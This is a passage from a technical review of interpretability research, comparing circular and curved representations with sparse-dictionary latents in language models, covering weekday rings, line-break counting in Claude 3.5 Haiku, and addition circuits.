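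Much of the difference between the two accounts is in the level of description. The same neuron can be described as following a rule about remainders after division by 5 or as reading from the circle of period 5. The main difference is whether the neurons work independently. In an unordered bag, each neuron raises the logits of certain answers regardless of how the others are arranged. In Feucht and colleagues' account, the neurons of one period write to a shared plane, and their outputs make sense only as parts of a single vector.

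Removing neurons does not easily distinguish circular representations from a bag of heuristics. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. This would happen with circular representations, but also with a bag of heuristics that had lost its parity rule. The shared planes and the transfer of sums between tasks favour circles, at least for layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 favours heuristics, because a periodic response would recur at regular intervals.

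The 28 neurons are encouraging for sparse dictionaries because they show that a short list of one-dimensional units can carry out a computation on circles. Someone could find those units and measure their importance without noticing a circle. But a list of 28 separate rules would not explain why the neurons fall into groups by period or why the outputs within a group add up to the right angle.

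## Do the points between known values mean anything?

Nearly all the arithmetic experiments moved an activation from one known value to another, such as from Monday's place on the weekday ring to Thursday's. They don't show what an activation means when it lies halfway between two values.

Two findings would show that the points between the days represent something: some inputs produce activations there, and moving an activation there has an effect that fits an intermediate value. If the ring represents time continuously, for example, "late on Tuesday" should land between Tuesday and Wednesday, and moving the activation for "Tuesday" to that point should shift the model's predictions toward a later hour. Whether these points represent something also affects how many latents a complete description needs.

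### The case for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues' weekday plots had nothing between neighbouring days, so they looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. They gave Mistral 7B phrases that combined each weekday with "very early" or "very late" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane in which the seven days vary most. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. However, they presented only plots as evidence and did not compare these phrases with ones unrelated to time.

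A more general argument comes from a theory of why such curves arise. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with a distance between every two of them. They assume that the model assigns each value its own direction, with nearby values getting nearby directions, and that for close values the cosine similarity of the two directions is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance between the values.

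The squared gap between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small distance $d$ between values, it is therefore about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. Each short step through the values becomes a step in activation space whose length differs by a constant factor, and adding up the steps gives

$$L(\text{path in activation space}) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\text{path through the values})$$

Under these assumptions, distance along the curve measures distance in meaning. Modell and colleagues tested this on 20th-century years in GPT-2, and on colour names and the dates of the year in a text-embedding model from OpenAI. For dates, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with distance around the calendar. The years came out in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. The fit improved to 0.99 when the years were measured on the scale $\log(2019 - \text{year})$,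 where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so the good fit needs confirmation on other models.

The theory does not establish whether points between weekdays mean anything. If a feature has only seven values, the theory predicts seven separate points, with no path between them to measure. The tests also estimate distance along a curve by moving between neighbouring observed points, so they check the order and spacing of known values. Dates are a better candidate for continuity than weekdays because "15th January" is an actual input between the first of January and the first of February.

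### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested intermediate points by intervention. They asked Llama-3.1-8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both counted towards Wednesday. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages and a second curve through the average output probabilities.

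They then steered from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or along a straight line. Steering along the curve from Tuesday to Friday moved probability through Wednesday and Thursday in order. The straight line cut across the inside of the ring, and probability jumped between non-neighbouring answers. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve, and how far the steered outputs departed from that curve in total.

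| Task | Questions | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. The $R^2$ was 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages, the weakest case.

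These results are good evidence that the order of the values matters to the output, but weaker evidence about the points in between. The fitted curve passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday by construction, so some of its advantage over a straight line must come from passing through known values in the right order. The output curve is itself an interpolation between seven average outputs. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve replaced only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation.

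Two of the tasks show that a smooth change in output is not enough to establish that the points between known values represent anything. Steering along the letter curve shifts probability smoothly from M to N, although nothing lies between those letters. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long random walk over it. The activations came to mirror the grid, and steering across a surface fitted to them again produced smooth transitions between neighbouring nouns, even though these nouns have no intermediate meanings.

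### Steps at the weekday token

Gupta and colleagues suspected that the smoothness depended on which layer Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at. At layer 28 of 32, the model has little computation left, so a change in the activation passes almost directly into the output. After an intervention at an early layer, the rest of the network can still respond to the change.

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve through the seven weekday averages, but steered at the weekday token in layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" because a question that requires a weekday as its answer might force the model into a discrete choice. Equal steps around the ring now changed the output little near each weekday and much more in between, so the response looked like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. They found the same contrast on the arithmetic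 questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, so a difference in prompts can't explain it.

They also measured sensitivity directly, as how much a very small change at layer 2 altered the activation at layer 28, at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. These extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gives the paper its title. The next table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between the days than at them.

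| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction at right angles to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is large along the ring but modest in other directions, while in GPT-2 XL it appears only along the ring. This is roughly what one would expect if later layers depend mainly on which day is represented and are unaffected by small deviations from it.

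The step from low sensitivity to discrete states relies on earlier work, which found that models often respond weakly to small changes around normal activations and more strongly elsewhere. On that basis, only the seven weekdays look like normal activations. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what causes the low sensitivity or whether it reliably marks normal activations. The weekday names in the output vocabulary also contribute to the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those tokens from the output, the effect shrank considerably, but the seven peaks between the days remained.

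### Looking for inputs between the days

Sensitivity doesn't show whether any input lands between two days, so Gupta and colleagues searched for such inputs. They first tested the time-of-day effect with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times. They reproduced the shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen in Mistral, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next.

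However, the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were about 44° to 60° apart. A ring that represented time evenly would place the beginning and end of a day roughly 26° on either side of its midpoint. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model did represent the hour clearly, but 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside the weekday plane.

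Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the small shifts affected the model's predictions. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour that the model predicted. Moving the weekday activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction that separates "early" from "late", which lies outside the ring, moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This contrast is the strongest evidence against a continuous ring of time, because the second result shows that the experiment could detect a shift in the predicted hour.

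Points between the days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering every pair of days and five levels of preference. The activations stayed near one of the two days' spokes and moved towards the centre as the preference weakened. When the sentence favoured neither day, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when it left no doubt about the day, but no closer in angle to the other day. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same pattern.

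Looking at individual activations matters here because an average over two clusters, one at each day, would have fallen between them and looked like a blend. But the clusters separate clearly only for days two or three apart. Clusters for neighbouring days lie too close together, which is a problem because the continuity of the ring depends on the gaps between neighbours.

The last search used ordinary web text. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday. They used some to find the weekday plane and analysed the other 32,799. The activations seem at first to fill the gaps between weekdays, because those for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

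To find out what caused the spread, they replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The spread fell to 0.23 and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly moved the whole ring to a new centre without rearranging the days. If the text had instead rotated "Tuesday" towards Wednesday, subtracting the average would not have removed the rotation.

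This search can miss relevant inputs. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Tuesday evening", and a model that reads left to right can't include "evening" in its activation at "Tuesday". The clock-time sentences avoid this problem by putting the time first. The excerpts also leave out non-weekday words that might belong on the ring, such as "weekend", which Engels and colleagues had found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. This is a real input that falls between two weekdays, although it refers to both days together and not to a time between them.

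Gupta and colleagues dispute that the arcs between the days carry meaning, but they do not consider the ring itself spurious. They note that their sensitivity results could depend on how they interpolated. They also point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so one would expect discreteness here more than for most concepts, and they suggest testing colour next.

### Quantities with real intermediate values

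The average of a list of numbers can take any value in a range. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number roughly matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's activations formed a smooth, strongly curved line. Varying the standard deviation instead produced another curve.

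Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise nine means, 50 apart. Each probe was useful only near its own mean, but the probes' directions changed gradually along the curve. The researchers could estimate the probe for a mean of 350, for instance, from the probes for 300 and 400 without training it. They remark that probes for unrelated categories such as cats, dogs and horses would not generally allow this.

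Steering is a sharper test here than with weekdays, because an intermediate value and a blend produce different outputs. An equal mixture of distributions centred on 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of about 100, has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of about 224. A belief that the mean is 500 should instead keep the standard deviation near 100. When Sarfati and colleagues steered halfway along a straight line, the model's predictions were much too widely spread. Steering along the curve shifted the mean to about 500 and kept the spread close to its original value. They intervened at the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show how earlier layers treat intermediate points.

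An experiment with an abrupt change in the numbers complicates one of the arguments about weekdays. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, Sarfati and colleagues switched to a mean of 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model passed through a state of high uncertainty instead of moving steadily along the curve of means. Being unsure whether the mean is 300 or 700 is different from believing that it is 500. Similarly, when a model is unsure whether the day is Monday or Thursday, its representation need not lie between the two, even if weekdays form a continuous ring. The uncertainty experiment is therefore weaker evidence against continuity than the time-of-day experiment.

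Intermediate values are also real in a video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained to predict frames from a simulation of a car trying to climb out of a valley. Steering along the curve for the car's position produced pictures of the car at successive places on the slope, while steering along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous pictures and then a jump. These pictures are more convincing than the 0.99 correlation between distances along the activation and output curves, because the researchers calculated the "output" positions from distances between the same activations.

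Probabilities can vary continuously even when they concern discrete states. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. An ideal observer who can't see the current state can still update the probability of each state after every token. With three states, the probabilities add up to 1 and define a point in a triangle, and the points that occur form a fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues found a linear projection of the residual stream that closely reproduced this pattern.

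This continuous representation poses no special problem for a dictionary. If the activation depends linearly on the three probabilities, three latents can describe every belief, with each latent's strength equal to the probability of one state, and this would meet the definition of compact capture. The curves that Sarfati and colleagues found are harder to capture, partly because the mean and the standard deviation do not combine additively. Adding the curve for one to the curve for the other did not reproduce the surface for both, so separate sets of latents for the mean and the standard deviation would leave an error.

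### Rings from word statistics

Rings can also form when every underlying property is discrete. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) starts from the observation that how often two months appear near each other in text depends only on the interval between them. For example, January and March co-occur about as often as June and August.

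Some standard algebra shows why this leads to a ring. Number the months from 0 to 11 and put their co-occurrence statistics in a table whose entry for months $i$ and $j$ depends only on $i - j$, counted around the year. The natural components (eigenvectors) of such a table are waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the 12 months. A word-embedding model, which gives each word one vector, has to compress the table and so keeps the strongest waves. If nearby months co-occur most and the rate falls off smoothly with the interval, the slowest wave is usually among the strongest, and it gives month $j$ the coordinates

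$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

These 12 points lie on a circle, and nothing in the calculation refers to a point between January and February.

Karkada and colleagues prove that this kind of symmetry determines the geometry of word embeddings and report that their predictions match large language models. The geometry persists even after they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They show that this would happen if some underlying variable controlled which words occur together. For months, that variable could be the season, because words like "snow" would still connect December with January. A continuous variable in the world may therefore have helped shape the ring of months, but this would not show that a model uses the points between months.

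*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries. In one example, the learned embeddings of musical chords form the circle of fifths, where C major is next to G major and no chord lies halfway between them.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) produce rings in an even simpler setting. They compress records of which words a piece of internet text contains. Correlations between words give rise to clusters of related words and cyclical arrangements, especially in models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The rings form in superposition from features that are all binary (a word is either present or absent), the kind researchers designed sparse autoencoders for.

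### Seven states and seven latents

For weekdays, the evidence on balance favours seven states, which supports the view that one latent per day is enough. When a sentence makes Tuesday less certain, the activation moves along a spoke towards the centre of the ring, and a Tuesday latent could also represent this by activating more weakly.

This is still an inference, because Gupta and colleagues did not train or examine any SAEs. A direct test would use Bhalla and colleagues' map of the weekday space, which divides the space into regions by which latent is most active. If a dictionary follows the model's own states, the borders between those regions should fall where the model is most sensitive. If the borders fall elsewhere, or move when researchers train another dictionary, they reflect the SAE more than the model.

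Discrete values do not always make a variable easy for a dictionary to capture. The years of a century are also a finite list, but the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues studied represented them largely with overlapping latents. A researcher still has to work out which of those latents belong together, whether or not the model represents 1987 as a separate state.

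## Circuit studies that describe one computation in both ways

Studies of weekdays and years show how a dictionary divides up a curve, but not how the pieces work together when a model uses the curve in a longer calculation. In a study first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues followed one such calculation from input to output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They described most of the steps both as interactions between latents and as operations on curves.

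### The line-breaking task

Emails, source code and scanned books often have a fixed maximum line width. To continue such a text correctly, a model must predict a newline wherever the next word would not fit. This is difficult because the model receives tokens without labels for their length, and the text does not state the line width.

The study's main example has lines of up to 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters and leaves room for 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9, including the space before it, so the model predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model continues the line.

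Gurnee and colleagues also removed the newlines from a range of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A curve for the character count

The model first needs the number of characters since the last newline. The average activations for the 150 counts form a twisting curve that lies mostly within the six dimensions mentioned earlier. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This doesn't imply that the model stores the count along a straight line, because a curve can bend through many dimensions and still advance steadily along one of them.

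To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its main dimensions at an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for the original count and adding the average for another count $c$:

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made this change at three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, adjusting the earlier token's count to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model broke the line.

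The inserted points were all averages for real counts, so the experiment does not test the points between them. That matters less here than it did for weekdays, because counts are whole numbers and the model does not separate neighbouring ones cleanly. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after layer 1 to identify the exact count, the typical error was five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads affect the count four times as much as the MLPs do. Five heads in layer 0 produce a rough estimate. Each attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so its attention pattern indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head's output converts this into characters, at about four per token, and corrects for tokens longer or shorter than average.

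The output of each layer 0 head lies almost on a straight line, but the heads switch at different points, and their outputs add up to a curve. These five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and adding heads from layer 1 raises this to 0.97.

### Why the curve ripples

Ideally, the activation for each count would be similar to those for neighbouring counts and perpendicular to those for distant ones. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but six dimensions hold only six mutually perpendicular directions, so the activations for some distant counts have to overlap.

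The pattern of overlap follows from some simple mathematics. Suppose the counts lie around a circle, which avoids the complication of a first and last count, and let $\theta$ be the angle between two of them. The ideal similarity is a narrow peak at $\theta = 0$. Such a peak is a sum of many waves, $\cos\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$ and so on, and each wave takes up two dimensions. In five dimensions there is room for a constant and the two slowest waves. If they have equal weight in each dimension, the similarity becomes

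$$s(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta\right)$$

This similarity falls from 1 at $\theta = 0$ to zero at 72° and $-0.25$ at about 104°, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing", and they found it in Haiku's average activations, their probes and the latents' decoder directions. The curve has to bend back and forth to produce these similarities, and the bends look like ripples in a three-dimensional plot.

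They got the same pattern from a simulation in which 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their nearest neighbours along the curve and repelled all the others. They describe rippled curves as an optimal compromise between using few dimensions and keeping values distinguishable. That claim rests on simplified models like this simulation, but it fits Haiku's curve fairly well. Waves explain at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the best possible subspace of the same size.

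A straight line would encode the counts less well. For 150 counts to stay distinguishable despite noise, the activation for 150 would have to be far longer than the activation for 1. A transformer also rescales its activations before each layer uses them, which would remove much of that difference in length.

### Rotating one curve against another

The model has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores at the newline tokens as a second curve, to find how much room is left. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the newline when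 the line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

The probes measure this rotation. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the count and width directions peaks at about 0.25, when the two numbers are equal. After the boundary head's weights transform these directions, the similarity peaks close to 1, when the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

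This comparison would not work with one dimension for each quantity, because the dot product would then be count times width, which keeps growing as either number grows and has no peak where they match. A linear map can shift every count on the five-dimensional curve above by the same amount, by rotating the first pair of coordinates through an angle $\varphi$ and the second pair through $2\varphi$. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most rippled curves do not allow this, so the model's curve is useful for more than storing the count.

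The first boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it can't determine the distance alone. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but together the outputs sum to a curve with a distinct point for each distance, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. Removing this subspace, like removing the one for the count, mainly damaged newline predictions. Replacing the representation in this subspace with the average for a different distance changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

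### Comparing the space with the next word

Near the end of the model, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie on two gently curved lines in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Because an activation is the sum of these two representations, each combination of space and length has its own position, and a flat boundary separates the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it does not. A single linear operation can therefore determine whether the word fits.

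Gurnee and colleagues tested a boundary of this kind on real text. The boundary scored 0.91 at separating newlines from other tokens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors arise because Haiku does not always predict the next word correctly. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the account leaves out words made of several tokens.

They then used the account to look for inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly looked like code. The test supports their account of the attention heads, but it does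 not favour curves over latents, because both descriptions include those heads.

### The same computation in latents

Gurnee and colleagues found the latents first, using a dictionary of 10 million latents that covers several layers. At the word "called", two of the ten latents for the character count are active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and one for about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the latents distinguish long lines less finely than short ones.

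Other families of latents respond to the line width, the distance from the end of the line, and whether the next word fits. On the "aluminum" prompt, the latent with the most influence on the output is active when the next word would be too long. Its two largest inputs are a latent for outputting "aluminum" and one for being close to the end of the line.

The count latents resemble place cells, which are neurons in mice and other mammals that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Along a straight track, place cells with overlapping ranges cover the whole length. The distance latents resemble boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. Brains also represent larger numbers less precisely. Gurnee and colleagues call these parallels suggestive but imperfect.

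However, the resemblance between latents and place cells may reflect the dictionary as much as the model. Place cells are parts of the brain, but latents belong to a dictionary that researchers trained separately from the model, using an objective that rewards dividing a curve into stretches.

Some evidence from the study reduces this worry. Dictionaries of different sizes learned count latents with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening. On a circle, rotating all the latents gives an equally good dictionary, but a line of text has a beginning, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this fixes the latents' positions. The larger dictionaries did not keep dividing the count into finer ranges, though they did contain some extra latents. For example, three latents cover roughly the same stretch of 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at every line width, one responds more strongly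 on wide lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of the line.

By the standards used so far, the ten latents reconstruct the curve well but do not capture it compactly. They outnumber its six dimensions, and different latents are active on different stretches of the curve. This tiling is unusually orderly, since every dictionary divides the curve in nearly the same way.

### How the graph led to the curve

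Gurnee and colleagues first tried using patching and probes without latents, and made little progress. They started with one-dimensional probes, did not separate the line width from the current count, and did not expect to find the width only at newline tokens.

The researchers used an attribution graph to identify the relevant quantities. They traced attention through pairs of latents and found that the most important pair joined a latent for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" to one for a current count of 35 to 50. Several count latents were often active at once with different strengths, which suggested that they might each cover part of a curve, so the researchers then looked for the curve directly.

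Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading text that activated them did not reveal how they differed. The differences became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues plotted the latents' activity on text with known line widths.

### What each description gains and costs

Latents help researchers find variables they had not thought of. They also describe steps for which nobody has found a curve, such as choosing the word "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on latents for those steps.

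The feature description incurs the complexity tax mentioned at the start. With ten latents for the count and, for illustration, an assumed ten for the width, a single boundary head would have 100 interactions between them, and three heads would have 300. The geometric description replaces each table of 100 numbers with one rotation. It also explains why the model needs several heads, and after discovering the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others.

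Curves take up the researcher's time and also lose information. The count curve averages over all lines with the same number of characters, so it cannot show how the representation varies with line width. The three overlapping latents show this variation, which a researcher with only the curve would probably miss. The two descriptions are therefore not equivalent in practice, even if they give the same average.

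### Reproductions in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers can't repeat the experiments on it. An informal web report, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged. The four GPT-2 models scored 12% to 20%, while Gemma 2 models scored 71% to 78%. Pythia-410m scored 64%, although it is much smaller than the largest GPT-2. The difference probably comes from the amount of wrapped text in each model's training data.

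T-Tech then trained linear probes for the character count at every layer and calculated how much of the variance among the average activations lay in three dimensions.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | $R^2$ at that layer | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
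| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The results confirm that several families of models represent the count on a smooth curve in few dimensions. Unlike in Haiku, the curve was never clearest in the first two layers, and three dimensions were usually enough to capture it. A curve in fewer dimensions can't separate neighbouring counts as sharply, so these models may count less precisely.

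The work is limited by its use of the same line width in every document. The characters used and the characters remaining always added up to 150, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The probes are also only correlational. For example, Gemma 3 models predict newlines well, but the probe on Gemma 3 4B has a low $R^2$, perhaps because a linear probe fits a strongly curved representation poorly.

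T-Tech also examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and found many latents with hill-shaped responses like those in Haiku. One in Llama peaked near character 62 and one in Gemma near character 69, and the peaks of the top 20 latents spanned nearly the whole line. The subspace spanned by the selected latents contained almost all of the average curve. The latents' directions therefore cover the curve, but this does not show that the encoder gives them the right strengths.

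The automatic labels for these latents often sounded plausible but did not describe their role in counting. A labelling system normally sees examples of text where a latent is active. For a count latent, those examples may share only a distance from the last newline, not a word or subject, and that distance is hard to notice in a short excerpt. Labels for a Tuesday latent would fail for a different reason, because its meaning is visible in the text.

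*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), a more recent preprint, includes a short case study of line breaking. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at several widths and also found that the curve in Gemma 3 4B appears late, as a smooth spiral at layers 18 to 22. However, they report that the same subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, so the model may have a usable count before the spiral is visible.

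They mainly study how a transcoder's latents relate to the neurons of the MLP it imitates. Of the eight latents at layer 20 with the cleanest peaks, seven had a response curve that followed a single neuron's, and most of those also had weights close to that neuron's. This makes the comparison with place cells more convincing, because the model's own neurons divide up the count. But of 142 latents across all layers that passed a looser test for a peak, only 27 had weights that closely matched a neuron's. The result also may not apply to Haiku, where attention heads contribute far more to the count than MLPs do.

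### Addition in an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, among other tasks. It describes the calculation entirely in latents. One group of latents estimates the size of the answer and another determines its last digit. "Lookup table" latents between the inputs and the answer respond to particular combinations of inputs. One of these is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. If the first group has narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, for instance, only 95 ends in 5.

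This looks quite different from the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, where addition turns points around circles. But the same latents could be stretches of those circles. At 36° per unit on the circle of period 10 and 3.6° on the circle of period 100, the translation would go as follows:

| Latent | Place on a circle |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | 216° on the circle of period 10 |
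| Second number ends in 9 | 324° on the circle of period 10 |
| Numbers end in 6 and 9 | both of these positions together |
| Answer ends in 5 | 180° on the circle of period 10 |
| Answer is between 88 and 97 | 317° to 349° on the circle of period 100 |

The angles for 6 and 9, 216° and 324°, add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the angle for 5. The lookup latent therefore gives the same result as the rotation for this pair of digits. A complete table would need an entry for each of the 100 pairs, while the rotation covers them all with one rule. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes a version of this rule in which a model solves a small addition problem on each of several circles in parallel. For 36 + 59, the remainders after division by 2 are 0 and 1, which add up to 1. The remainders after division by 5 are 1 and 4, which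 add up to 5 and so leave 0. The only digit that leaves 1 when divided by 2 and 0 when divided by 5 is 5.

Nobody appears to have tested this translation in Haiku. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the nearest test, starting from the 28 neurons that other researchers had identified as central to addition in Llama-3.1-8B. They examined three transcoders for the same layer and selected the latents that write to the neurons' output subspace. These latents covered the same periods as the neurons, and most closely matched individual neurons.

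In one of the three, a transcoder with 131,072 latents, removing the contributions of all 87 selected latents reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while switching off the neurons reduced it to 23.6%. Removing only the contributions of the 63 latents most similar to neurons reduced accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only those of the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The joint effect is much larger than these two results would suggest, so the two groups may partly compensate for each other.

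The experiment shows that ordinary latents can carry out addition on circles, which makes the translation more plausible. But Shabalin and Piotrowski studied a different model, and they chose latents because those latents wrote to an already known subspace, rather than starting from an attribution graph with lookup latents and discovering circles underneath. Researchers could test the translation in Haiku by checking whether the decoder directions of the ten last-digit latents lie in order around a ring, and whether rotating an activation by 36° in that plane raises the last digit of the answer by one.

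### What a graph of one prompt can show

Each attribution graph describes only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are a biased sample. They treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or activating groups of latents in the original model.

These tests can confirm that the named latents matter on a prompt, but they may not show what different prompts have in common. In the "aluminum" example, a width latent for 40 to 60 characters and a count latent for 35 to 50 combine to signal that the line is nearly full. In a text with lines of 100 characters, two other latents would combine to signal this. A researcher could collect dozens of accurate graphs like these and not notice that the model is always comparing a width with a slightly smaller count.

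The dictionary contains the information needed to find the rule. The model's weights determine how strongly every width latent interacts with every count latent in a boundary head, including pairs that were not active on any of the prompts. If both families are sorted and their interactions plotted, the strong ones should form a band just off the diagonal. But sorting them requires knowing that the latents form two ordered families, which no single graph shows.

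For addition, even graphs for all 100 possible pairs of last digits might not show whether the model uses a table or a rotation, because both can produce the same connections in every graph. Damaging one table entry should affect only sums with that pair of digits, whereas damaging the plane of the circle should affect many pairs at once. A simple first test would be to suppress the latent for 6 and 9 and measure accuracy on sums with other pairs of last digits.

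## Dictionaries whose unit is a subspace

With ordinary dictionaries, researchers have to work out after training which latents form one ordered family. If a dictionary's unit were a small group of directions, this grouping could happen during training. Several recent designs work this way, and on most matched tests one of their units captures more of a curve, or of a family of concepts, than one latent does. Some of those tests favour larger units by construction, so the true advantage is probably smaller than the measured one.

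### Block sparsity

Let the columns of $D_g$ be the $b$ directions of block $g$, which switch on or off together, and let $z_g$ be the $b$ numbers that set how much of each direction to use. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ blocks whose codes have the greatest length $\|z_g\|$. Sparsity limits only the number of active blocks. Inside an active block, the code can take any values, including negative ones, at no extra cost.

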